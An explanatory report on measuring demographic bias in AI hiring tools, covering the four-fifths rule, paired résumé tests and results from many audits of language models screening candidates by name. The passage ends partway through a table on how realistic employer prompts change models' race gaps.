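# Hidden Bias in AI Hiring Tools: Rare Cases, Underrepresented Groups and the Gap Between Tests and Real Use

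## What do AI hiring tools do, and how is their bias measured?

AI hiring tools are programs that employers use to find, score, rank, summarize or reject job applicants. Many employers buy them from vendors, so one vendor's software can screen people for hundreds of jobs at unrelated companies. Bias in such a tool means a systematic difference in treatment or outcome between groups of applicants, whichever group it favors. Employers and vendors usually look for it by comparing how often the tool advances members of a few large groups, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants. This comparison is easy to calculate but can miss a lot of bias.

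### One application, from advertisement to interview

AI can affect a potential applicant's chances of getting an analyst job at a large bank before they apply. Social networks and job sites use machine learning (programs that learn patterns from past data) to predict who will respond to an advertisement, and they show it to those people. Someone who isn't shown the advertisement usually never learns of it and doesn't appear in the bank's records. Any measure that starts from the people who applied will therefore miss a skew in who saw the advertisement.

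If the person applies, software first parses the résumé, splitting it into employers, dates, degrees and skills. A second program then scores it against the job description and may rank it against the other applications. Older products mostly count matching keywords. Newer ones may ask a language model, an AI system trained on text, to compare the two documents and give a score. Some scoring tools learn from an employer's past hiring, which is risky if that hiring was skewed toward one group. Amazon built such a tool in the 2010s, and its engineers found that it downgraded women.

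The bank may also send the applicant to an online test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from one vendor, pymetrics, in which applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The classifier gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the outcome changed from "do not recommend" to "recommend" at 0.5. The employer influenced the process mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

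The next step may be a recorded interview, in which the applicant answers written questions on camera and software transcribes and scores the answers. HireVue is the best-known vendor. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms as of May 2023. In newer products, a chatbot or synthetic voice runs the interview and asks follow-up questions. Finally, a language model may condense the résumé, test results and transcript into a paragraph for the recruiter. The summary isn't a decision to reject anyone, so there is no pass rate to compare between groups, but a recruiter in a hurry may never read the information it left out.

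In principle a person makes the final decision, but how much say that person has in practice depends on the number of applications. The average job in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications, and the software did not recommend about 42% of them. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, reasoning that nobody could review that many applications by hand.

### How common the tools are

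Adoption figures vary widely. The most useful recent ones come from *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), a survey by SHRM, the US association for human resources (HR) professionals. In December 2025, 39% of respondents said their HR departments had adopted AI, and 27% said their departments used it in recruiting, the most common use. Sixty percent of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Résumé parsing and interview scheduling were typical tasks, while matching candidates to jobs was among the more advanced ones.

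These numbers are rough because SHRM drew the respondents from its own panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. Still, SHRM asked employers directly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a much higher figure: over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with hiring algorithms. Part of the difference may be wording, since "algorithm" can cover a keyword filter that an HR manager would not call AI. A survey of organizations also counts a ten-person firm and a national retailer once each, though the retailer receives far more applications, so the share of applications that go through an AI tool is probably well above 27%.

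### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The standard measures start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that a tool recommends or advances. Write $s_A$ for the selection rate of group A, and $s_B$ for that of group B, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio for group A is one divided by the other:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

If a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

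US agencies have compared such ratios with a fixed benchmark since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, according to the 2024 text from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. But a smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

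Deciding whether a gap could be luck takes a second calculation, the two-proportion z-test. It starts by pooling both groups to get one overall selection rate, $p$, the best estimate of everyone's chances if group made no difference. If the tool advances $k_A$ of the $n_A$ applicants in group A and $k_B$ of the $n_B$ applicants in group B:

$$p = \frac{k_A + k_B}{n_A + n_B} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n_A} + \dfrac{p(1-p)}{n_B}}}$$

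The bottom of the second fraction is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, and z is the observed gap divided by that size. In the example, $p$ is 100/200 = 0.5, the typical chance gap is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.071, and z is −0.20 / 0.071, or about −2.8. By convention, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. Researchers such as Bommasani and colleagues use the term "adverse impact" only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is significant, as in the example.

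Small changes to the example show how the two conditions behave.

| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio for A | z | Adverse impact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | −2.8 | Yes |
| 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.67 | −1.3 | No: could be chance |
| 5,700 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.95 | −4.3 | No: ratio above 0.8 |
| 77 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.81 | −3.7 | No: ratio above 0.8 |

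The first two rows have identical selection rates but different group sizes. With only 20 people in each group, the test cannot distinguish a large gap from chance. In the last row, the tool rejects 23% of group A and 5% of group B, so members of group A are more than four times as likely to be rejected. The ratio still meets the four-fifths benchmark because it compares selection rates, not rejection rates, which makes the rule lenient when a tool passes nearly everyone.

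Many tools produce a score or a ranking, so somebody has to choose the cut-off for counting a candidate as "selected". The same scores can give a different impact ratio at a different cut-off. The pymetrics analyses used 0.5, but some clients saw results in three color-coded tiers and others saw them in fifths. With a ranked list, the selection rate depends on how far down the recruiter reads.

The other choice is which part of the process to measure. Suppose hiring has three stages, each with an impact ratio of 0.9 for the same group. Each stage passes, but the ratios multiply, so the whole process fails at 0.73. The reverse can also happen. A tool that advances 50% of group A and 70% of group B has a ratio of 0.71. If interviewers then pick 28% of the remaining A applicants and 20% of the remaining B applicants, 14% of each group is hired. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" approach, federal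 agencies that see no adverse impact in the total process usually don't ask the employer to examine its components, so this tool's low ratio would probably go unnoticed.

The guidelines also list the groups for which employers should keep records: the two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups. Age and disability fall under other laws. The list has no combined categories, such as Black women.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

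An impact ratio measures results, so it cannot show whether a tool reacted to group membership or to something else that differs between groups. US law has long separated the two cases. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, and a plaintiff has to prove intent, which is difficult when a program did the sorting. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral has unequal results. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, with limited exceptions. Validity is how well a tool's scores track real suitability for the job. An employer can try to show it by correlating scores with job performance, by demonstrating that the test samples the job's actual tasks, or by showing that it measures a trait the job requires. Many employers may have little such evidence for their AI tools. In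 the SHRM survey, 56% of HR professionals said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

A tool can appear unbiased on one measure and biased on the other. For example, a tool might ignore names but deduct points for every year out of work, in a pool where more women than men have taken a year out. Replacing a woman's name with a man's would not change her score, but the tool would still advance fewer women. Another tool might take two points off any résumé with a woman's name, in a pool where the women would otherwise score two points higher than the men. The selection rates would match, giving an impact ratio of 1.0, but replacing a woman's name with a man's would raise her score by two points.

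A proxy is a detail, such as a college or a hobby, that reveals group membership without stating it. A tool that marks down graduates of a historically Black college uses a neutral-looking fact, but the effect may be hard to distinguish from marking down Black applicants directly.

The legal standing of disparate impact in the United States is in dispute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to even out results. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes the opinion as binding on all federal agencies, while *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, holds that it binds only the EEOC. Both agree that it is not a court ruling, and Congress has not changed the statute.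 The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change how bias is calculated, but it may affect how many employers calculate it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

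### The paired test

In a paired test, a researcher checks for unequal treatment by submitting two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. The method grew out of field experiments on human employers.

The most famous of these studies is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in the *Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune* between July 2001 and May 2002. They randomly assigned each résumé a distinctively white or African-American name and counted the interview callbacks. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* reports that it took about 10 résumés to get one callback with a white name and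 about 15 with an African-American name. Those figures correspond to selection rates of roughly 10% and 6.7%, an impact ratio of 0.67.

The result is convincing because the names were assigned at random. A real Lakisha and a real Emily might differ in schooling or experience, but random assignment across thousands of résumés spreads such differences evenly between the names. A name may suggest social class as well as race, but Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for this and found little evidence that employers were inferring class. They also found that a better résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with African-American names, so the gap did not close for strong candidates.

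Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters ran the experiment at a scale that let them compare companies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied considerably between firms, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.9 points.

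The study's gender results show how an average can hide discrimination at individual firms. Across all the firms, contact rates for men and women did not differ significantly. But the gender gap varied between firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, larger than the spread for race. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, explains that some employers favored women and others favored men. If the gaps followed a bell curve centered near zero, about a third of the firms would have favored one sex or the other by more than 2.7 points. The experiment also found no significant average difference for applicants who listed an LGBTQ+ club or gender-neutral pronouns, but that average could also hide differences between firms.

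Testing software for bias is cheaper and better controlled than testing recruiters. A recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so researchers in field studies assign names at random and can measure only average differences. A scoring program can process the same résumé twice without the first run affecting the second, so a tester can change only the name and see how the result changes for that one application. Most bias audits of language models use this basic design.

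### Three kinds of evidence

Paired tests are a type of controlled test, meaning that the tester chooses or builds the inputs. The main advantage of controlled tests is that they can show what caused a score to change. If two applications differ only in the name and receive different scores, the name caused the difference, provided the tool gives the same answer to the same input or the tester repeats the run often enough to average out the noise. The tester can also create enough applications from a rare group for a statistically reliable result. But invented résumés may not resemble real ones, and outside researchers often test a general-purpose language model because they have no access to the product an employer configured. Controlled tests also don't measure how many real people a bias has affected.

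Vendor audits have that access. The vendor or an auditor examines the actual product, and sometimes how the vendor trained it. In a study that pymetrics funded, for instance, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Other audits compute impact ratios from records of past applicants, which is roughly what New York City's Local Law 144 requires. Their results depend heavily on who picked the data and whether the auditor pooled many jobs into one figure. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that auditing a model in isolation cannot show the outcomes once employers use it.

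Those outcomes appear in deployment data, the records of what a tool did with real job applicants. Outsiders rarely get to see such data, but the pymetrics records, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, are an exception. With records like these, researchers can calculate the impact ratio for each job and follow one person across employers, which neither a field experiment nor a single company's files allow. The records are less useful for identifying causes, because unequal selection rates may reflect the tool, the mix of people who applied, or both. Group membership is also often missing. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records had not stated their race. Nor can the records establish whether the tool chose well, because employers find out how the people they hired perform but almost never how rejected applicants would have performed.

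## What do controlled tests of language models find, and why do they disagree?

In most recent controlled tests, changing only the name on a résumé shifts a language model's decisions slightly or not at all on average. When there is a consistent gap, it usually favors Black and female candidates. Several older tests found the reverse, and two studies of the same version of ChatGPT reached opposite conclusions. The models have changed, but researchers also asked different questions, used different names and counted different outcomes.

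### Fourteen models, one-word answers

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the widest of the recent comparisons, covering 14 models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment but put a language model in the employer's place. They built four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real entry-level US job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, and these came from the lists of distinctively Black and distinctively white names that earlier field experiments had used.

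Gao and colleagues showed the model one candidate at a time, along with the posting's employer, job title, location and date. They told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. They then subtracted the share of yes answers for Black-coded names from the share for white-coded names, and likewise the share for women from the share for men, with 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, a positive gap favors white or male candidates, a negative gap favors Black or female candidates, and "n.s." marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

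| Model | Race gap (white minus Black), points | Gender gap (male minus female), points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
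| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one to significantly favor white candidates or men. Its race gap was about as large as the 2.1-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters measured among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-coded names and four showed no significant race gap. The race results for Gemini and Grok and the gender result for Gemma are weak, because they are not significant after correction for the number of models tested.

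Most of these gaps are far too small to breach the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo selected 91% of candidates, so its 2.12-point gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. Even Llama-3.1-8B's 3.01-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.93 for white candidates. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which selected only a quarter of candidates. Its 5.80-point gap means it selected roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. That gives an impact ratio of 0.79 for men, the only result in the study that would count as adverse impact.

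### Counting the pairs that disagree

The z-test from the previous section assumes two separate groups of people. Here each Black-coded candidate is paired with a white-coded candidate who has the same résumé, and in most pairs the model gives both the same answer. Those pairs don't show which name it favors, so McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no.

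For GPT-3.5-turbo, the white-coded twin alone got a yes in 953 pairs, and the Black-coded twin alone got one in 443. Call these counts $b$ and $c$. If the name made no difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be like a coin flip, and each count should be near 698. The test measures how far the split is from even:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

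Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap is 953 minus 443, or 510 pairs, which is 2.12% of the 24,024 pairs. Since the four pairs that share each job posting may resemble one another, Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole postings as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

A non-significant result on this test doesn't mean the names had no effect. For GPT-oss-120b the counts were nearly even, at 1,382 and 1,421, so the test statistic is only about 0.5. Yet the twins got different answers in almost 12% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of those flips may be noise, because the model's answers aren't perfectly repeatable even though Gao and colleagues set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

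### Two earlier results that point elsewhere

Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) reported much worse results. They put names associated with different races and genders on English résumés and tested three embedding models, which match texts by similarity instead of writing an answer. The models favored female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the racial disparities resembled those already known from older hiring software.

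*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025) reported a more mixed result. According to Keita and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes the experiment as covering several language models. Neither "pro-minority" nor "anti-minority" describes these scores. An audit that compared only men with women would have reported a bias against men and missed that Black men did worst.

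### Did the models change?

Gao and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of post-training, the stage in which developers use examples and feedback to shape a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. On this view, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced patterns in the text it learned from, later training overcorrected, and the newest methods are bringing the gaps close to zero. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points in order of release.

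But one 2023 model that approved nine in ten candidates is weak evidence for a trend, and other results from the same period don't fit that trend. Tamkin and colleagues found favoritism toward women and minorities as early as 2023. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé-screening studies of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive race and gender bias and the other found neither, a disagreement that a change of model can't explain.

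Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested the post-training explanation more directly. They compared the base (before post-training) and finished versions of ten open models from 2025 or later. The model chose between two candidates for a job, one of whom appeared in eight versions that varied race, gender and age. Each model made 121,600 decisions, covering 76 occupations, ten set-ups per occupation and 20 repetitions of each candidate version.

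After post-training, models were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more favorable to Black and female candidates than their base versions. Without Gemma 3, which went from −7.1 to −0.2 points, and Granite 4, which went from −6.5 to +1.0, the average shift for race was close to zero. Without one outlier, the gender shift fell to 0.5 points but stayed significant. So post-training can remove a large bias against Black candidates in a particular model, but it doesn't reliably push models toward favoring them. The study has no models from 2023, so it doesn't test the effects of changes since then, including any in the training text.

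### Matching text and answering questions

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which also work differently from the models Gao and colleagues tested. An embedding model turns a document into a list of numbers, and software ranks résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. Nobody asks the model for a judgment, so it has no instruction to follow or answer to moderate. Any association between a name and an occupation in the numbers can directly affect the ranking.

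The effect of gendered wording can vary widely between models and languages. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 embedding models on pairs of freelancer profiles that differed only in gendered wording, such as pronouns and the masculine or feminine form of a job title. In English, where the profiles in a pair differed by a few pronouns, the average profile moved by less than half a position in the ranking. In French, one widely used model, E5 (base), moved profiles by an average of 525 positions in a collection of about 4,000, almost always in favor of the masculine version. Most of this movement was far below the part of the list a recruiter would read, but the top ten also changed substantially. Another model, Arctic Embed (v2, l), had little consistent preference for either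 gender and was the best at finding suitable profiles.

These profiles contained no names, so the benchmark neither confirms nor refutes Wilson and Caliskan's findings. Its results do show that language models can't be treated as one category. An employer whose search tool uses embeddings learns little from an audit of a chatbot, and an audit in English may not predict how the same tool behaves in French.

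### Rating, ranking, or yes and no

The format of the question may also explain some of the disagreement. Lukk (2026) found that when models allocated charitable aid, they favored minority applicants if they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them if they ranked requests side by side. If hiring worked the same way, an auditor could find bias for or against minority applicants depending on the format chosen.

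Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked this for hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, asking for a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. They chose 36 comparisons between groups before collecting data, and none was statistically significant after correction. In the hiring ratings, Black-associated names gained 0.047 of a point, about half of what Lukk found. In the yes-or-no version, the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance.

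A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a real effect, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their triage data to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but its results for gaps of 0.10 or less were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With extra hiring data, they could rule out an average ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 of a position in hiring, but they could not rule out penalties of that size in lending or triage.

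Vohra and Ravikiran let the models rank candidates as tied, which may explain part of the difference from earlier audits. When the four résumés were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time, and they did the same when only a hobby differed. To get any rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to spread the names over résumés of varying quality. If an audit forbids ties, the model has to rank identical candidates anyway, and the order in which they appear can then decide the result.

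Order mattered even in these mixed lists. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a position, at least as much as any demographic group did. Roy and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Their four models chose the stronger of two résumés far more often when it was listed second, and two of the models chose it less than half the time when it was listed first. An auditor who always lists the white candidate first could mistake this preference for racial bias.

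Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness, because they hide changes that don't cross the threshold. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A small penalty for a name wouldn't change that decision either. The same may be true of GPT-3.5-turbo, whose 91% yes rate leaves little room for a gap between groups.

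### Hired more often, for less money

The direction of bias can depend on which decision a model is asked to make, even with the same model and résumé. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from 2024 in which seven models read 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. In separate requests, the models rated the candidate's qualifications, decided whether to hire and proposed a salary. Overall, they were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with otherwise identical résumés, and they mostly rated women as more qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less pay, though the pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across all industries.

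In November 2026, Keita and colleagues looked at pay in more detail with five older models. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models estimated average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, whether the instructions described an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert with fairness training.

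The male and female versions also differed in their adjectives. Male versions had words such as "decisive" and female versions had words such as "empathetic", because real descriptions of men and women tend to differ that way. To separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues mixed them on 300 résumés, so that some "decisive" candidates were women and some "empathetic" ones were men. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in every model they tested. Under the ordinary-recruiter instructions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it by $911 to $1,208 a year in three of four models. Under the senior-expert instructions, they raised it in only one.

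GPT-4o-mini was the only model for which the name made no significant difference. In the main experiment it had valued the male versions $899 higher, so that gap seems to come mostly from the adjectives. In Gao and colleagues' test, the same model favored women by 1.85 points. Two auditors with sound data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4o-mini discriminates against men or women.

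### Which current models have researchers tested?

The models that Keita and colleagues tested are of limited use for judging current tools, and one of them, GPT-3.5, is no longer available. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), another audit from November 2026, tested the newest models in these audits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers matched 572 résumés without names to 11 jobs and added a line at the top giving either a name or an explicit label such as "Gender: Female". The models rated each résumé on seven criteria, and a formula combined the ratings into a score out of 100.

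Neither GPT model showed a significant effect of gender, ethnicity or region of origin on scores or ranks, and the average differences were at most about a third of a point. But over seven runs on unaltered résumés, GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same person typically varied by about four points. In an average run, nearly 30% of its usual top five dropped out of the shortlist, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With 572 résumés and noise like GPT-6 Luna's, the test could detect only average gaps of roughly half a point or more, so it rules out large biases better than small ones.

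Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed options without writing text. JEV gave almost the same score every time, so the test could detect much smaller effects. Black-associated names, for example, scored 0.24 points higher than white-associated names, and women's names scored 0.16 points higher than men's. These differences are statistically significant but very small. Noise in the GPT models' scores would hide gaps of this size, so the results don't show that JEV is more biased than those models.

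The most recent evidence on other developers' models comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Roy and colleagues add four more downloadable models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Their main name test compared Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting. Scores for some individual pairs of names still differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, while other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Roy and colleagues looked for such cases after the main analysis, so these examples show that large gaps occur but not how often.

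### How researchers build test résumés

A paired test requires two equally good résumés. The safest method is to take a finished résumé and change only a few words. Keita and colleagues did this and checked automatically that nothing else differed between versions. Gao and colleagues assembled their candidates' résumés from lists of schools, employers and job titles that fit each posting's location and industry. Both methods keep the qualifications fixed, but privacy concerns make real résumés hard to share, and assembled ones can lack detail.

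Researchers increasingly have a language model write the test résumés. In the procedure Yashwant and colleagues describe, the model first writes neutral résumés with no name, age, nationality or disability. Some fit the job and some deliberately don't. The model is then told to add a particular identity to each résumé without changing the skills and experience. Six neutral résumés, plus nine versions of each with different identities, make 60 documents. The unsuitable candidates matter because a tool might raise the score of every candidate with a certain identity. A test with only strong candidates could miss that, since they would have made the shortlist anyway.

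In their own example, most identities combine several signals. One is a young woman who lives very far from the workplace, speaks French and Arabic, and has a disability. If her score drops, nobody can tell which of these details caused it.

The larger risk is that the writing model changes more than it should. When asked to rewrite a neutral engineer's résumé as that of a 55-year-old woman, it might also soften "led" to "supported". Yashwant and colleagues propose to check for such drift by comparing how well each variant and its base résumé match the job. But the audit uses the same similarity score to look for bias, so a large difference could come from either unintended edits or a biased ranking. Human reviewers are a better safeguard. Roy and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write résumés with particular qualifications added or removed, then asked 15 specialists to judge which versions were stronger.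 The specialists agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average.

Yashwant and colleagues also advise against using one model, or two from the same family, to write and score the résumés. A model may give higher scores to text in its own style and may fail to detect stereotypes that entered the résumés during writing. Recent audits follow this advice only in part. In Roy and colleagues' audit, the model that wrote the résumés and one of the four that scored them both come from OpenAI. Ul Haq and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-6 Luna, on names that GPT-6 Luna had produced as typical of each group. That is a milder problem, because GPT-6 Luna wrote none of the qualifications.

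Synthetic profiles also differ from real ones in vocabulary and structure. Jouanneau and colleagues modeled synthetic profiles on real ones from a freelance platform, then compared the two. The synthetic profiles had a vocabulary of 22,000 words, against 33,000 in a real sample of equal size, and were longer but had fewer paragraphs. They were still realistic enough to be useful, as a matching model trained on them got 80% of the improvement that real data would have given.

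### What a name leaves out

A name is a weak and imprecise signal of race, and most tests don't check whether the model associates it with the group the researcher intended. Keita and colleagues did check, using fuller profiles that also listed affiliations and languages. The models recognized Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates almost every time, but identified the white versions as white in only 8% of answers and the Native American versions correctly in 48%. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A "white" résumé in such a test may therefore be closer to one with no stated race, and an audit may find no gap for Native American names only because the model didn't identify them as Native American.

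The number of names also matters. Bone and colleagues used 500 names for each combination of race and gender, so a few unusual names are unlikely to account for the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used five per combination, and Ul Haq and colleagues gave each résumé two names per group.

Swapping names also leaves the rest of the application unchanged, so it can't detect a penalty for career breaks or other details that differ between groups. Résumé wording is one such detail, and Keita and colleagues' crossed experiment suggests it can matter more than the name.

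Finally, the result may depend on the job advertisement, which most audits treat as background. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six models with differently worded advertisements. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that emphasized cooperation partly reversed the effect. Coded exclusionary language had a larger effect, lowering the scores of non-white candidates. An audit that uses one neutral advertisement for every pair would not detect these effects.

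## Does a fair result hold when the test becomes more realistic?

A fair result in a simple test does not reliably hold in a more realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models that treated Black and white candidates almost equally when the prompt was simple. When the prompt described an actual employer, the same models accepted Black candidates more often than white candidates with identical résumés, in one case by an average of nearly 12 percentage points. The models also favored women over men. No one appears to have fully repeated the study on current models, and part of the effect may come from how many candidates a model accepts.

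### Adding an employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from IT workers. They made four versions of each, with names and pronouns that signaled a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They then told the model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 study, prohibited both penalizing and favoring historically disadvantaged groups, and warned of legal consequences. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary job requirements. The longest was several paragraphs on equal opportunity and warned that a screening model might favor one group "even with good intentions". Earlier studies had found that simple instructions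 of this kind remove most bias.

Karvonen and Marks made the test more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page and, usually, the job's location. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates because the job had drawn more than 200 applications for 10 interviews. The model answered yes or no, either directly or after a sentence or two of reasoning.

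The table gives the advantage of Black-coded names in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favored white-coded names. The share of all candidates the model accepted is in parentheses, and a dash marks a combination that Karvonen and Marks did not report.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | Meta's details, reasoning first | Reasoning first, top 10% only |
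| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 (87%) | 12 (40%) | – | – |
| Gemma-3 12B | −1 (86%) | 10 (54%) | – | – |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0 (93%) | 4 (83%) | – | – |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0 (95%) | 2 (80%) | – | – |
| Claude | 1 (84%) | 9 (68%) | 2 (84%) | 8 (62%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 (80%) | 8 (49%) | 0 (87%) | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 1 (75%) | 7 (59%) | 4 (80%) | 5 (20%) |

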